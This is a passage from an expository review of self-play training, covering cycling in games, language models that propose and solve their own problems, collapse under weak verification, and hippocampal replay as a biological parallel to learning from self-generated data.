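
This correction depends on newer versions being better overall, not just against their immediate predecessors. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the best reply to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. The best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. Each new player always beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first.

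Testing each new player against the last one does not reveal cycling. AlphaGo Zero used such a test, replacing its best earlier version only if the new one won at least 55% of their games. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that switched from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock would pass this test at every switch, with a 100% win rate.

Keeping past opponents helps. Suppose each new player in rock-paper-scissors chooses the move with the highest average score against all earlier players, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. The first player chooses rock, and if two moves tie for best, the new player repeats the previous player's move. The pool of players then develops as follows.

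| Players in the pool | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average score of the best reply to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 0.08 |

With 1,000 players in the pool, the best reply to a player that picks a random member for each game gains only 0.026 per game. That player has become hard to exploit, although every individual member is still easy to beat.

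Most real games are partly circular and partly a matter of strength. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric game with a winner and a loser is the sum of a part in which each player has a fixed rating and a part in which every player's wins and losses balance out. For games with a large circular part, they train new players against a weighted mixture of the stored ones, with weights chosen so that no stored player beats the mixture. A variant encourages each player to build on its strengths instead of repairing its weaknesses, to keep the population varied. In two games about dividing limited resources between several contests, both methods did much better than plain self-play, and the variant did best.

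Chess also has cycles, in which one strategy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found them in records of online games. Simulated training against a stored population still converged as long as the population started with at least 50 strategies, because the groups of strategies that mattered were never much larger than 50.

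AlphaZero did well without any such population. It even dropped AlphaGo Zero's 55% test and always generated games with its latest network. AlphaGo Zero's training had also shown none of the oscillation that earlier research had led Silver and colleagues to expect. One likely reason is that overall strength matters more than circular effects in Go and chess. Search may also help, because it looks for replies to the current position and doesn't rely entirely on habits learned against the latest opponent.

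### Language models that set their own problems

Most language tasks have no opponent to beat, so self-play usually has the learner act as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which tries to solve them. The proposer earns a reward for problems of suitable difficulty, which is meant to challenge the solver as much as an equally strong opponent would.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose and solve programming tasks. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out the output, a possible input, or the program from the other two. Python also checks the answer, and the solver earns a reward of 1 if it is correct.

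The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, r, over several attempts. It is 1 − r, which is zero if every attempt succeeds, except that it is also set to zero if every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. The proposer also sees some of its earlier tasks and has to write something different, which is meant to encourage variety.

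Although all the tasks involved code, training on them raised the average maths scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained by RL on human-selected coding problems gained only 0.65 points in maths on average. Larger models also benefited more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, because the models had already learned from human text and code, and Python supplied the answers.

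R-Zero, another 2025 system, poses maths questions but has no program to answer them. It trains two copies of a model, one as proposer and one as solver, and treats the solver's majority answer as correct. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) describes a proposer reward that favours questions on which the solver is uncertain and penalises wording that repeats other questions in the same batch. A badly posed question can also make the solver uncertain, so this reward is a less reliable guide than one based on checked answers. R-Zero's performance reportedly peaks early and then declines.

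Mishra attributes the decline to a narrowing range of questions. A proposer can avoid the penalty by rewording the same few types of problem. His alternative, Prism, sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning and rewards the proposer for questions from groups it has neglected. It outscored five similar systems on six of seven maths benchmarks, including problems from the AMC, a US maths contest, where it beat R-Zero by 4.0 points. Prism relies on some real data, because its groups come from about 12,500 human-written problems.

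### Checking which tasks enter training

These systems decide which tasks to train on and how to reward the answers, two decisions that are easy to confuse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. Their 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. An execution check allowed a task into training only if the program ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the check off, any response in a readable format could enter training.

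The solver earned reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other attempts at the task. The proposer earned more reward the more often the solver failed, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer gave as correct. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small controlled language with 15 operators, where every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the controlled language.

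| Execution check | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the controlled language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
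| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, runs learned with the execution check and collapsed without it under every combination of rewards. The runs with the check also got better at predicting inputs and writing code, while those without it got worse at both.

The controlled language helps to separate two causes of collapse. Without the check, a solver rewarded for agreement got worse in both languages. As with majority-vote rewards, it learned to repeat the same wrong answer, and in Python it did so on almost every task within about 200 steps. A solver rewarded for predicting the true output collapsed only in Python, where the training set filled with programs whose output could change from run to run, for example because Python may print the members of a set in a different order. The solver could predict one possible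 output and still be marked wrong. This can't happen in the controlled language, and there the solver stayed near its starting accuracy.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict check is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without one. Only the Python experiments support the second claim. In the controlled language, true-output rewards prevented collapse without a strict check, though they brought no clear improvement. The first claim is too broad. Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote rewards led to collapse on human-written contest problems, which had definite answers and would have passed any check of this kind. The gains in the controlled language are also small, and each accuracy comes from only 150 test problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.04.

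### A better proposer can speed up the collapse

In the Python experiments, with the check off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the model surprisingly collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the claimed output. Pu and colleagues explain that using the true output steers the proposer towards clean, well-structured programs. Agreement is easier to reach on these, so the solver learns sooner that agreeing is enough. Using the true output in the proposer's reward doesn't help, because the solver's reward still doesn't depend on it.

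This mechanism was not tested separately. In Python, the effect was only on how fast the runs collapsed, and both ended near zero. In the controlled language, the model with the better-informed proposer finished at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the other model.

### How strict the check has to be

Pu and colleagues also let a fixed percentage of failed tasks pass the check, basing the solver's reward on agreement and the proposer's on claimed outputs. Accuracy was 0.674 when no failed tasks passed. Letting 5% through from the start lowered it only to 0.668, and 20% only to 0.651, but at 40% it fell to 0.004.

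Problems appeared in training much earlier. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The damage was slower to appear on a broader set of tests. With a 40% leak, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level.

Feedback between the two roles may explain why the change is so abrupt. Suppose half of the proposer's tasks are faulty and the check lets through 40% of the faulty ones. Then 29% of the tasks that enter training are faulty. If training on them makes the proposer worse, so that 90% of its tasks are faulty, that share rises to 78%, even though the check has not changed. If the check let through only 5% of faulty tasks, the same decline would raise the share from 5% to 31%.

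Relaxing the check once the model is stable, to admit more varied tasks, can still reduce accuracy. When Pu and colleagues introduced a 5% leak after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. Oddly, this did more harm than the same leak from the beginning, though the difference may partly reflect variation between runs. Neither experiment found any benefit from a leak.

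Even with the strict check, the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were both valid and at a suitable difficulty. In the run that used true outputs for both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by reusing old tasks, and stopped improving at about step 440.

### Problems that are difficult but useless

A task can be valid and difficult without teaching the learner anything useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this from long training runs on theorem proving. The goal was for a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements in the proof checker Lean. For each statement that the solver had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one. The solver attempted every statement eight times, and the proposer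 received a higher reward for statements that were hard but not impossible.

Over time, the proposer learned to make its statements difficult by making them complicated. More than 80% of its statements came to have conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original ones, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length. The solver had many more provable statements to train on, but they did not help it prove more of the original ones.

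Bailey and colleagues address this with a guide, a frozen copy of the original model that scores each new statement for its clarity and its relevance to the unproved one. They multiply the proposer's reward by this score. With the guide, the statements stayed close to the originals in length and in the share with "or" conclusions.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family proved in four attempts at each. The smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each statement and trained on them, so this result doesn't show that it is the better prover in general. Ordinary RL is a more informative comparison. Curves fitted to the results suggest that self-play with the guide would eventually prove 7% more statements than RL would. Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that RL never proved,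 although it had twice as many attempts in total.

The guide accounts for only a small part of this advantage. The fitted limit was 67.1% of statements with the guide and 65.5% without it, and the fits vary by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer a specific unproved statement mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both that statement and the guide, self-play did no better than RL. The proposer also had to keep learning, because the solver soon mastered everything a frozen proposer produced.

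The solver can also cause the proposer to fail. When the solver was trained with an RL method that quickly made its proofs less varied, it came to prove most statements either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward for either kind of statement, so it had nothing to learn from, and self-play again did no better than RL alone.

The guide is part of the learner, but people wrote its scoring instructions. Bailey and colleagues based them on the faults they found in statements generated during a long trial run. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with useless complexity by defining useful structure in advance. The model writes planning problems, such as how to schedule production at the lowest cost, and an external program finds the best solution. The proposer gets a higher reward when the constraints in a problem interact,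 but no extra reward for duplicated constraints. This reward worked better than one based on the solver's success rate.

### The argument from learnable information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper from March 2026, argues that self-play eventually stalls unless each round's data contains more learnable information than the last. It measures this information by epiplexity, the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract.

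The proposer and solver start from the same weights, so neither knows anything about the world that the other doesn't. But writing a problem can take much less computation than solving it, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring the result. According to the paper, self-play can continue only if three things happen:

- The difference in difficulty between posing and solving stays within the solver's reach, and the solver's improvements are passed back to the proposer and verifier.
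- The learner's capacity grows, through more parameters or longer reasoning.
- The system seeks out new information from outside.

The paper's self-play experiment used Absolute Zero's three kinds of task and ended with a worse solver. The epiplexity, or learnable information, of the generated problems fluctuated sharply over the rounds instead of rising. This direct evidence is limited because it does not show that the run would have succeeded if epiplexity had risen.

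AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample. It improved for three days with a network of fixed size, a fixed number of simulations per move and no outside information except the rules. The supply of learnable information may well have grown, since stronger players create positions that weaker ones never reach, but that growth did not require more capacity or new outside sources. Both may matter more for language models, whose proposers have to invent problems that a game would produce automatically.

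The argument fits the plateau that Pu and colleagues found, where the model stopped improving once the proposer ran out of suitable new tasks. It explains their collapses less well, because learnable tasks are of little use if the reward does not depend on learning them. Programs with unpredictable outputs are noise to any learner, which is consistent with the argument. But clean programs, which should be easier to learn from, hastened the collapse of a solver rewarded for agreement.

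Another difficulty is that epiplexity does not measure relevance. The long "or" statements in Bailey and colleagues' experiment did not help the solver prove its target theorems, yet their epiplexity could have been high. Nobody has measured it.

The case for outside information has more support. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 30 billion parameters to write whole interactive environments, such as word games, and then act in them. They found it critical to show the model documents from a large text collection as it designed each environment. The largest model averaged 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than it did when trained on the best fixed set of environments. Part of this gain may come from the designer's reward, which is the solver's score with a hint minus its score without one. This reward is zero for environments that are impossible even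 with the hint or trivial without it.

Outside examples also make generated tasks more varied. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had language models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each model produced. The most varied model produced the equivalent of 12 kinds without examples. Drawing on a whole set of 175 human-written requests raised the figure to 29, more than the 20 in the human set itself.

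### Self-play without a verifier for the target problem

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Self-Play* how much a model can gain without any of these outside documents or examples. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model one hard programming problem and no way to check its solutions. A proposer wrote simpler, related problems, and a solver trained on them. When the hard problem was about the greatest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, one simpler problem was to find the largest number that divides at least K items in a list.

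The method uses a verifier only for the generated problems. The proposer writes a reference program for each problem, and Python runs it to produce the correct outputs. A filter discards programs that crash, take too long or always give the same output, much like the execution check in Pu and colleagues' experiments. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, whereas Absolute Zero favors problems that the solver almost never gets right.

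On problems that the original model solved in fewer than 70% of attempts but at least once in 512, this training raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points, with most of the gain coming within ten training steps. The method also did more than amplify the model's most common answer. A majority vote did slightly better than self-play when the correct solution was the most common one, but self-play did better when it was the second most common. Self-play also solved some problems where the correct solution ranked third or lower, on which voting failed completely.

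The model's capacity stayed fixed and it gathered no outside information, so a short run of self-play can succeed without two of the March paper's three requirements. But on problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts, the average gain was close to zero. Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that the proposer could not find a series of simpler problems leading to solutions the model almost never produced, and that reaching such solutions probably requires outside information or a much stronger search.

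## Hippocampal replay in animals and people

Engineers choose what a self-play system trains on and can inspect every example. In an animal, the possible training samples are brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus. Researchers have to infer what these bursts represent and whether any part of the brain learns from them.

### Place cells, ripples and decoding

Many cells in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in one particular place. These place cells can fire up to ten times as fast there, according to *Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021). As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another. When the rat later rests or sleeps, the same cells often fire again in the same order or in reverse.

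Most recordings of replay come from sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of synchronised activity with an oscillation of 100 to 250 cycles per second. According to *Brain neural patterns and the memory function of sleep*, these arise during sleep when cells in the hippocampal area CA3 start firing together without an outside trigger and drive a massive burst in the neighbouring area CA1.

To decode a burst, researchers first measure how often each cell fires at each place while the animal is awake. Suppose cell A fires ten times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, and cell B does the opposite. If A fires once in a 20-millisecond window and B stays silent, the left end is ten times as likely as the right, or 91% likely if both ends were equally likely beforehand. Repeating the calculation for successive windows gives a path, which typically runs 15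 to 20 times faster than the animal moves, according to *The content of hippocampal "replay"*.

Random firing can also look like a path. Five cells that fire once each can do so in 120 different orders, of which one matches the track forwards and one matches it backwards. About 17 of every 1,000 such random bursts would pass for replay, so researchers have to show that they find more matches than chance would produce. Even then, decoding shows only which waking activity a burst resembles, not that the rat is remembering or planning anything.

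In people, researchers usually have to record from outside the skull, which gives a much coarser signal. They train a classifier to recognise the brain activity evoked by each of several pictures, then look for the same patterns during rest.

### What happens when ripples are interrupted

The first causal evidence came from sleeping rats. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) trained rats to find food in an eight-arm maze. While the rats slept afterwards, each ripple triggered an electrical pulse that cut it short. These rats learned more slowly and performed consistently worse than control rats that received pulses outside ripples. In *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning*, Ego-Stengel and Wilson (2010) gave each rat two tasks a day and disrupted ripples after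 only one of them. The rats learned that task more slowly than the other, and differences between individual rats can't explain the result.

In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples in awake rats as they ran on a track with three parallel arms joined at one end. The rats earned food by visiting the centre, left, centre and right arms in a repeating cycle. An inbound choice, from an outer arm to the centre, depends only on where the rat is. An outbound choice, from the centre to an outer arm, also requires remembering which outer arm the rat visited last.

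In six rats, a pulse ended each ripple within 25 milliseconds of its start and silenced CA1 for about 100 milliseconds. Four control rats received the pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds after detection, which left the activity during the ripple intact. Four more controls had no implants. Every rat ran two 15-minute sessions a day for eight days.

All six rats with interrupted ripples learned the outbound rule more slowly than all eight others. Only two of the 3,003 ways to pick six rats out of fourteen separate the groups so completely, so the probability of this happening by chance is below 0.0007. The six rats made inbound choices as well as the others did. Their place cells were also equally stable, with an average correlation of 0.80 between the day's two sessions, compared with 0.81 in the control rats. Reactivation during later rest was normal too, so the pulses had not simply damaged the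 hippocampal map or prevented consolidation in general.

Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, used light instead of electrical stimulation to disrupt brain activity in rabbits. They trained the rabbits to blink in response to a signal and showed them a bright light between trials. The rabbits learned particularly poorly when the light followed a ripple. The light left the ripple intact but changed the brain activity that came after it.

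Not every memory task depends on waking ripples. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, repeatedly gave rats new locations to learn and found that disrupting the ripples did not impair learning. This is compatible with the results of Jadhav and colleagues, whose rats had trouble only when they had to combine their current location with a recent choice.

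These experiments test ripples more directly than replay. A pulse removes everything that happens in CA1 during a ripple, including activity that nobody has decoded. It may also leave some replay untouched, since Widloski and Foster (2025) found in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* that replay in awake rats can occur without a ripple. Roscow and colleagues cite other evidence, including one experiment in which disrupting replay but not the ripple slowed learning, and another in which prolonging ripples improved memory. The most direct test would be to create a replay from scratch and see whether memory improves, but they said nobody had yet done this.

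The evidence in people is weaker because it is mostly correlational. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a 2026 review, reports that electrodes inside the human brain have recorded replay during ripples in sleep, and that stronger and more precise replay predicts better memory the next day. However, better initial learning could produce both the stronger, more precise replay and the better memory.

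### Recorded or generated?

Replay resembles retraining on the original real data if the hippocampus replays stored experience, but any new sequences it generates are the learner's own samples. The experiments show that at least some sequences are new.

In 2010, Gupta and colleagues recorded hippocampal activity in rats running a maze with a left and a right loop. Some replayed paths cut directly from one loop to the other, a route the rats had never taken. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) points out that such shortcuts were rare. The rats also replayed the loop opposite the one they had just visited, especially on days when they ran only one of the two.

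Stella and colleagues (2019) found that replay in rats that had foraged in an open area resembled a random walk. They measured how the distance between two replayed positions grows with the time between them. On a random walk, distance grows with the square root of time (an exponent of 0.5), while on a straight path at constant speed it grows in proportion to time. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, give the measured exponents as 0.45 to 0.53. The rats' own movements did not follow this pattern, so replay was not a copy of them. The pattern may not hold for all replay, since Krause and Drugowitsch reported in 2022 that most ripples in awake animals contain paths with momentum.

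Human replay can also depart from experience. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for ordering objects, then showed them new objects in a scrambled order. During rest, brain activity representing the new objects followed the order the rule implied, not the order they were shown in.

A new sequence can still consist entirely of recorded pieces. Diekmann and Cheng's model stores only single steps between neighbouring places. It picks the next step at random, favouring steps that are frequent, rewarded or close to the last one, and temporarily blocks steps it has just replayed. This is enough to produce both shortcuts and random walks with exponents between 0.47 and 0.57.

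*A unifying account of replay* proposes an even simpler source. In its model, the brain links each item it experiences to a slowly changing context, a weighted average of recent experiences. During rest, one item becomes active and brings back its context, which activates another item with a similar context, and so on. Neighbouring items have similar contexts, so the chain usually follows the original order or its reverse. Where two routes overlap, the chain can cross from one to the other and produce a shortcut. The model doesn't calculate which sequences would be useful, and it reproduces many of the recorded patterns only qualitatively.

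The recordings therefore show that some sequences are new, but not how the brain makes them. *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay* suggests the neutral term "offline sequential activity" for sequences that may not repeat any experience.

A recent experiment suggests that new offline patterns matter for learning. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026) trained rats for 30 days to associate six flavours with six places in a maze, then replaced three or all six of the flavours. The rats chose at near chance level in the first session with the new flavours, but after sleep or rest they suddenly did well on all of them. They learned the new flavours in 1.1 sessions on average, compared with 16.3 for the original set.

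Changes in hippocampal activity during the period of sleep or rest predicted this jump, and interrupting ripples during that time prevented it. Ripple-related activity was therefore necessary for the jump. The experiment can't separate the effect of newly generated patterns from that of ordinary replay, because the pulses used to interrupt ripples disrupted both.

### Retraining the cortex

In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, and the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. During rest, the hippocampus replays new memories interleaved with old ones, so that the cortex can learn from new experiences without overwriting what it learned before.

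Roscow and colleagues illustrate the theory with a network that has learned to classify animals and is then shown a penguin, which has feathers and wings but swims instead of flying. Training on the penguin alone makes the network worse at classifying other birds. Mixing in examples of other birds prevents this, as it does in artificial generative replay.

The theory fits the finding that people with hippocampal damage often lose recent memories but keep older ones, which the cortex would have gradually learned by then. But it doesn't explain why vivid, detailed memories seem to depend on the hippocampus however old they are. The experiments on ripples tested whether rats learned a task, not whether replay protected their older knowledge. Barry and Love (2022), in *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation*, note that evidence that replay is how animals avoid catastrophic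 forgetting "has not been forthcoming to date". Experiments support the division into two systems, but the claim that interleaving prevents forgetting in brains still rests mainly on models.

### Replay for planning

Replay might also improve decisions. In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a value for each action, which is the reward it expects after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, it updates the value of the action it took, using the reward it received and the value of the best next action.

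Suppose a rat takes three steps along a corridor and finds food worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. With a learning rate of 1, the first run changes only the value of the last step, from 0 to 1, because the rat updated the earlier steps before it found the food. Replaying the steps in reverse gives the second step a value of 0.9 and the first a value of 0.81. Replaying them forwards would take two passes to reach the same values, because the first pass would update the first step before the second had any value. This could explain why reverse replay often occurs while animals are consuming a reward.

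Richard Sutton's Dyna method, from 1990, does this with simulated experience. The agent learns a model of which place and reward follow each action, and between real steps it updates its values from transitions that the model generates. This lets the agent work out the consequences of what it already knows without repeating the real journey. If the model is wrong, the updates will be wrong too until real experience corrects the model.

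Mattar and Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain replays the experience that would most improve its future choices. They score each possible replay by multiplying its gain by its need. Gain is how much the resulting update would increase expected reward each time the animal reaches the replayed place, and need is how many times the animal can expect to be there, with later visits counting for less. A replay with a gain of 0.5 and a need of 2 scores 1.0, while one with a gain of 0.9 and a need of 0.1 scores 0.09. This rule favours reverse replay after an unexpected reward and forward replay before a journey, and researchers have observed both patterns.

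It is hard to see how a brain could follow Mattar and Daw's rule exactly because, as Diekmann and Cheng point out, it would have to try an update for every stored experience, measure the benefit, and undo the update before choosing which one to replay. Diekmann and Cheng's own rule avoids this. In simulated tracks and mazes, its reverse mode learned almost as fast as Mattar and Daw's rule and clearly faster than random replay. Its other mode produced more of the shortcuts found in rats' replay but did only slightly better than random replay, so realistic-looking replay is not always the most useful for learning a route.

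The context account also explains some of the evidence for planning. Changing the size of a reward changes how often rats replay a path backwards but not how often they replay it forwards. This could mean that reverse replay updates values, but a larger reward could also make the end of the path more memorable, so that more chains start there and run backwards.

Mattar and Daw's rule predicts that reverse replay will decline more than forward replay as an animal learns a task. In rats that learned the same task over eight sessions, both declined at similar rates, which favours the context account. This result counts against the exact rule, but not against the broader idea that animals use replay to make decisions.

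### Training a generative model

Consolidation also makes people's memories more abstract and moves them towards what usually happens. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) explains this by proposing that replay trains a generative model in the cortex.

One study simulated the hippocampus with a network that memorises an image after one exposure. When given random noise, this network produces one of its stored images, which represents replay. The researchers stored 10,000 images in it and used the replayed images to train a second network, a variational autoencoder. After training, the second network could complete a partial image without the first network, and it could also generate new images.

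In a fuller version, the hippocampus stores only what the cortex cannot predict. If someone saw an unfamiliar animal on a walk in a forest, the hippocampus would store a short code for "forest" and the details of the animal. Recall rebuilds the forest from general knowledge and adds the animal. This saves space, but it makes part of every memory a sample that the cortex itself generated.

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) extended the idea to stories, using language models to represent the cortex. In the model, the hippocampus stores a compressed gist of each story, along with its most surprising parts. The cortex reconstructs the story from these and trains on its own reconstruction, which Spens and Burgess call an "approximation of approximation". The simulated memories lost detail and shifted towards expectations,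 much as people's memories do. This resemblance supports the model, but other mechanisms could produce similar distortions.

Barry and Love tested whether generated samples can help a learner recognise new examples. They took an image network that could already recognise 1,000 categories and trained it on ten new ones, with 1,170 photographs of each. After each simulated day, they measured one layer's responses to the photographs, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to each category's responses, and drew new patterns from these curves. The network then trained on these patterns during the simulated night.

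Replay from a late layer let the network reach in seven days the accuracy that usually took ten. Over 30 days, the benefit was statistically significant only on days 2 to 6 and day 8. Replaying generated patterns worked about as well as replaying the exact activity each photograph had evoked. Generated patterns helped much less in early layers, where activity reflects simple features such as edges.

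After only one day of real photographs, replay alone raised accuracy from 32% to 83%. The information came from the photographs, since the bell curves summarised the activity they had evoked and every replayed pattern had the correct category label. The network had not learned everything it could from one pass through the photographs. Even so, replay alone never matched a network that kept seeing real photographs. The later days used the same photographs, slightly rotated or shifted, so this difference shows that returning to real data helps even when they contain nothing new.

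### Dreams as training

Some theories extend this idea to dreams. An early one is the wake-sleep algorithm, which Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026) describe in *The hippocampus as a generative model*. The algorithm trains one network to generate sensory data from hidden causes and another to infer the causes from the data. In the wake phase, real data train the generator. In the sleep phase, the generator starts from a cause, such as "banana", and produces an example. The cause then serves as the correct label for training the other network. The label is correct only for the generator's version of a banana, so the method depends on real data to keep the generator accurate.

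*Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues, 2021) models non-REM and REM sleep as having different roles in training a network. In non-REM sleep, the network reconstructs single memories from partly hidden images. In REM sleep, when dreams are most common, it mixes several memories with noise to generate new images. One part of the network learns to make these images look real while another learns to tell them from waking input, so the real images set the standard for the generated ones. The network needed training on the mixed images to group pictures by the kind of object they showed, and training on the partly hidden images made this grouping more robust.

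Hoel (2020), in *The Overfitted Brain*, suggests that dreams prevent the brain from learning the details of daily life too closely. The strangeness of dreams would serve the same purpose as the noise engineers often add to training data. This conjecture fits the finding that fewer than 2% of dream reports repeat a specific memory, but that finding doesn't show that dreams improve learning.

Hippocampal replay also differs from dreaming. It occurs during quiet wakefulness, and the classic recordings in sleeping rats come from non-REM sleep.

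### What might keep the loop from degrading

If the cortex trains on imperfect reconstructions night after night, errors could build up as they do when generative models collapse. Neuroscientists have proposed several mechanisms that might prevent this, supported by different kinds of evidence.

The simplest explanation for why replay does not degrade animals' learning is that they have new experiences every day while awake, which can correct errors from replay. The role of these experiences in preventing degradation is an inference, supported by simulations such as the one in which replay alone fell short of continued learning from photographs.

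A separate store of episodes could also help. As long as the hippocampus keeps its own record, each night's training can start from it instead of the previous night's reconstruction. Patients with hippocampal damage provide experimental evidence for two memory systems, but only models suggest that a separate hippocampal record prevents errors from accumulating. In the later model by Spens and Burgess, this record can fade once the cortex has learned an event, which would end the protection. The 2024 simulations did not include fading or limits on storage, so they don't test this.

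If each replay strengthens a memory, that memory will be replayed more often and can crowd out others. The context model counters this with a hypothesised suppression that makes recently active items less likely to start a replay. Rats show a similar pattern in experiments. They replay familiar places less often and sometimes replay the less-visited arm of a maze more often.

Barry and Love had a small second network learn which categories to replay. It favoured the categories that the main network classified least accurately, which evened out accuracy across categories. Average accuracy did not improve, because accuracy fell on the categories that had been strong. The second network was rewarded for improving accuracy on real labelled photographs, which makes it an external verifier, and a sleeping brain has no obvious equivalent.

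Recent experiments suggest that the brain selects among replays in some way, but they don't show that it has a verifier to distinguish accurate sequences from inaccurate ones. Widloski and Foster found that ripples accompanied replay only when it passed through certain parts of the area, regardless of where the rat was. These parts changed when barriers appeared, so ripples may mark the replays most relevant to learning or novelty. The rats were awake, however, and the recordings don't show that the brain learned more from the marked replays. Bhattarai and Dragoi studied sleep, but they removed ripples in general and did not test how the brain selects among them.

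Another possible safeguard is to filter what enters long-term memory. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2024) presents a model in which long-term memory changes only when short-term memory already recognises an event. Suppose 10 of every 100 events belong to a repeating pattern and the other 90 are accidental. If short-term memory recognises 6 of the 10 and wrongly recognises 2 of the 90, then 6 of the 8 events that reach long-term memory, or 75%, belong to the pattern.

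In simulations, this gate made long-term memories much more reliable. Fruit flies have a similar circuit, which stores an association between a smell and an outcome for the long term only after repeated pairings. The gate is still only a model for the mammalian hippocampus. It tests for repetition, not truth, so it would let through an error that occurs consistently.

A network may sometimes be able to recover a damaged memory on its own. In *Self-recovery of memory via generative replay*, Zhou, Yeung and Schapiro (2023) trained networks on a series of tasks and then let them learn only from their own samples. Standard generative replay changed nothing, as expected when a classifier trains only on its own labels.

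In their alternative, the network generates an image and a label together, then processes the image again and learns from any mismatch. On handwritten digits, this raised accuracy by 3 to 24 percentage points, depending on the version of the task. When they shuffled the labels, accuracy fell by 9 to 33 points. The network could recover only what its weights still contained. The experiment covered a single offline period, so it doesn't show that recovery would continue over repeated offline periods.

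### Distorted memories as the cost

Hoel objects to the idea that replay strengthens memories, arguing that the sleeping brain can't check a memory against the event, so replay could introduce errors as easily as it removes them. Experiments have also shown that reactivating a memory can change it.

Suppose someone remembers an unusually small office, and each reconstruction moves its remembered size 10% of the way towards that of a typical office. After ten reconstructions, 35% of the original difference remains if each one starts from the last, and 90% remains if each one starts from the original record. The first procedure is like replacing real data with generated samples, and the second is like keeping the real data. Nobody knows how large the shift is in a human brain or how closely repeated replay follows either procedure.

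The models by Spens and Burgess produce such shifts in a single consolidation. One example is boundary extension, in which people remember seeing more of a scene than the picture showed. The models also predict which details of a memory should survive. A strange animal in the forest is hard to predict, so the hippocampus stores it directly, while the trees around it come mostly from general knowledge and are easier to distort.

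The same general knowledge lets the cortex recognise new situations and fill in missing information, so some distortion may be a side effect of generalisation. Nalluru and colleagues suggest that a disturbed version of this process, in which internally generated activity no longer matches the world well, could contribute to the hallucinations and delusions of psychosis. This is a conjecture, and the experiments on ripples in healthy rats do not test it.
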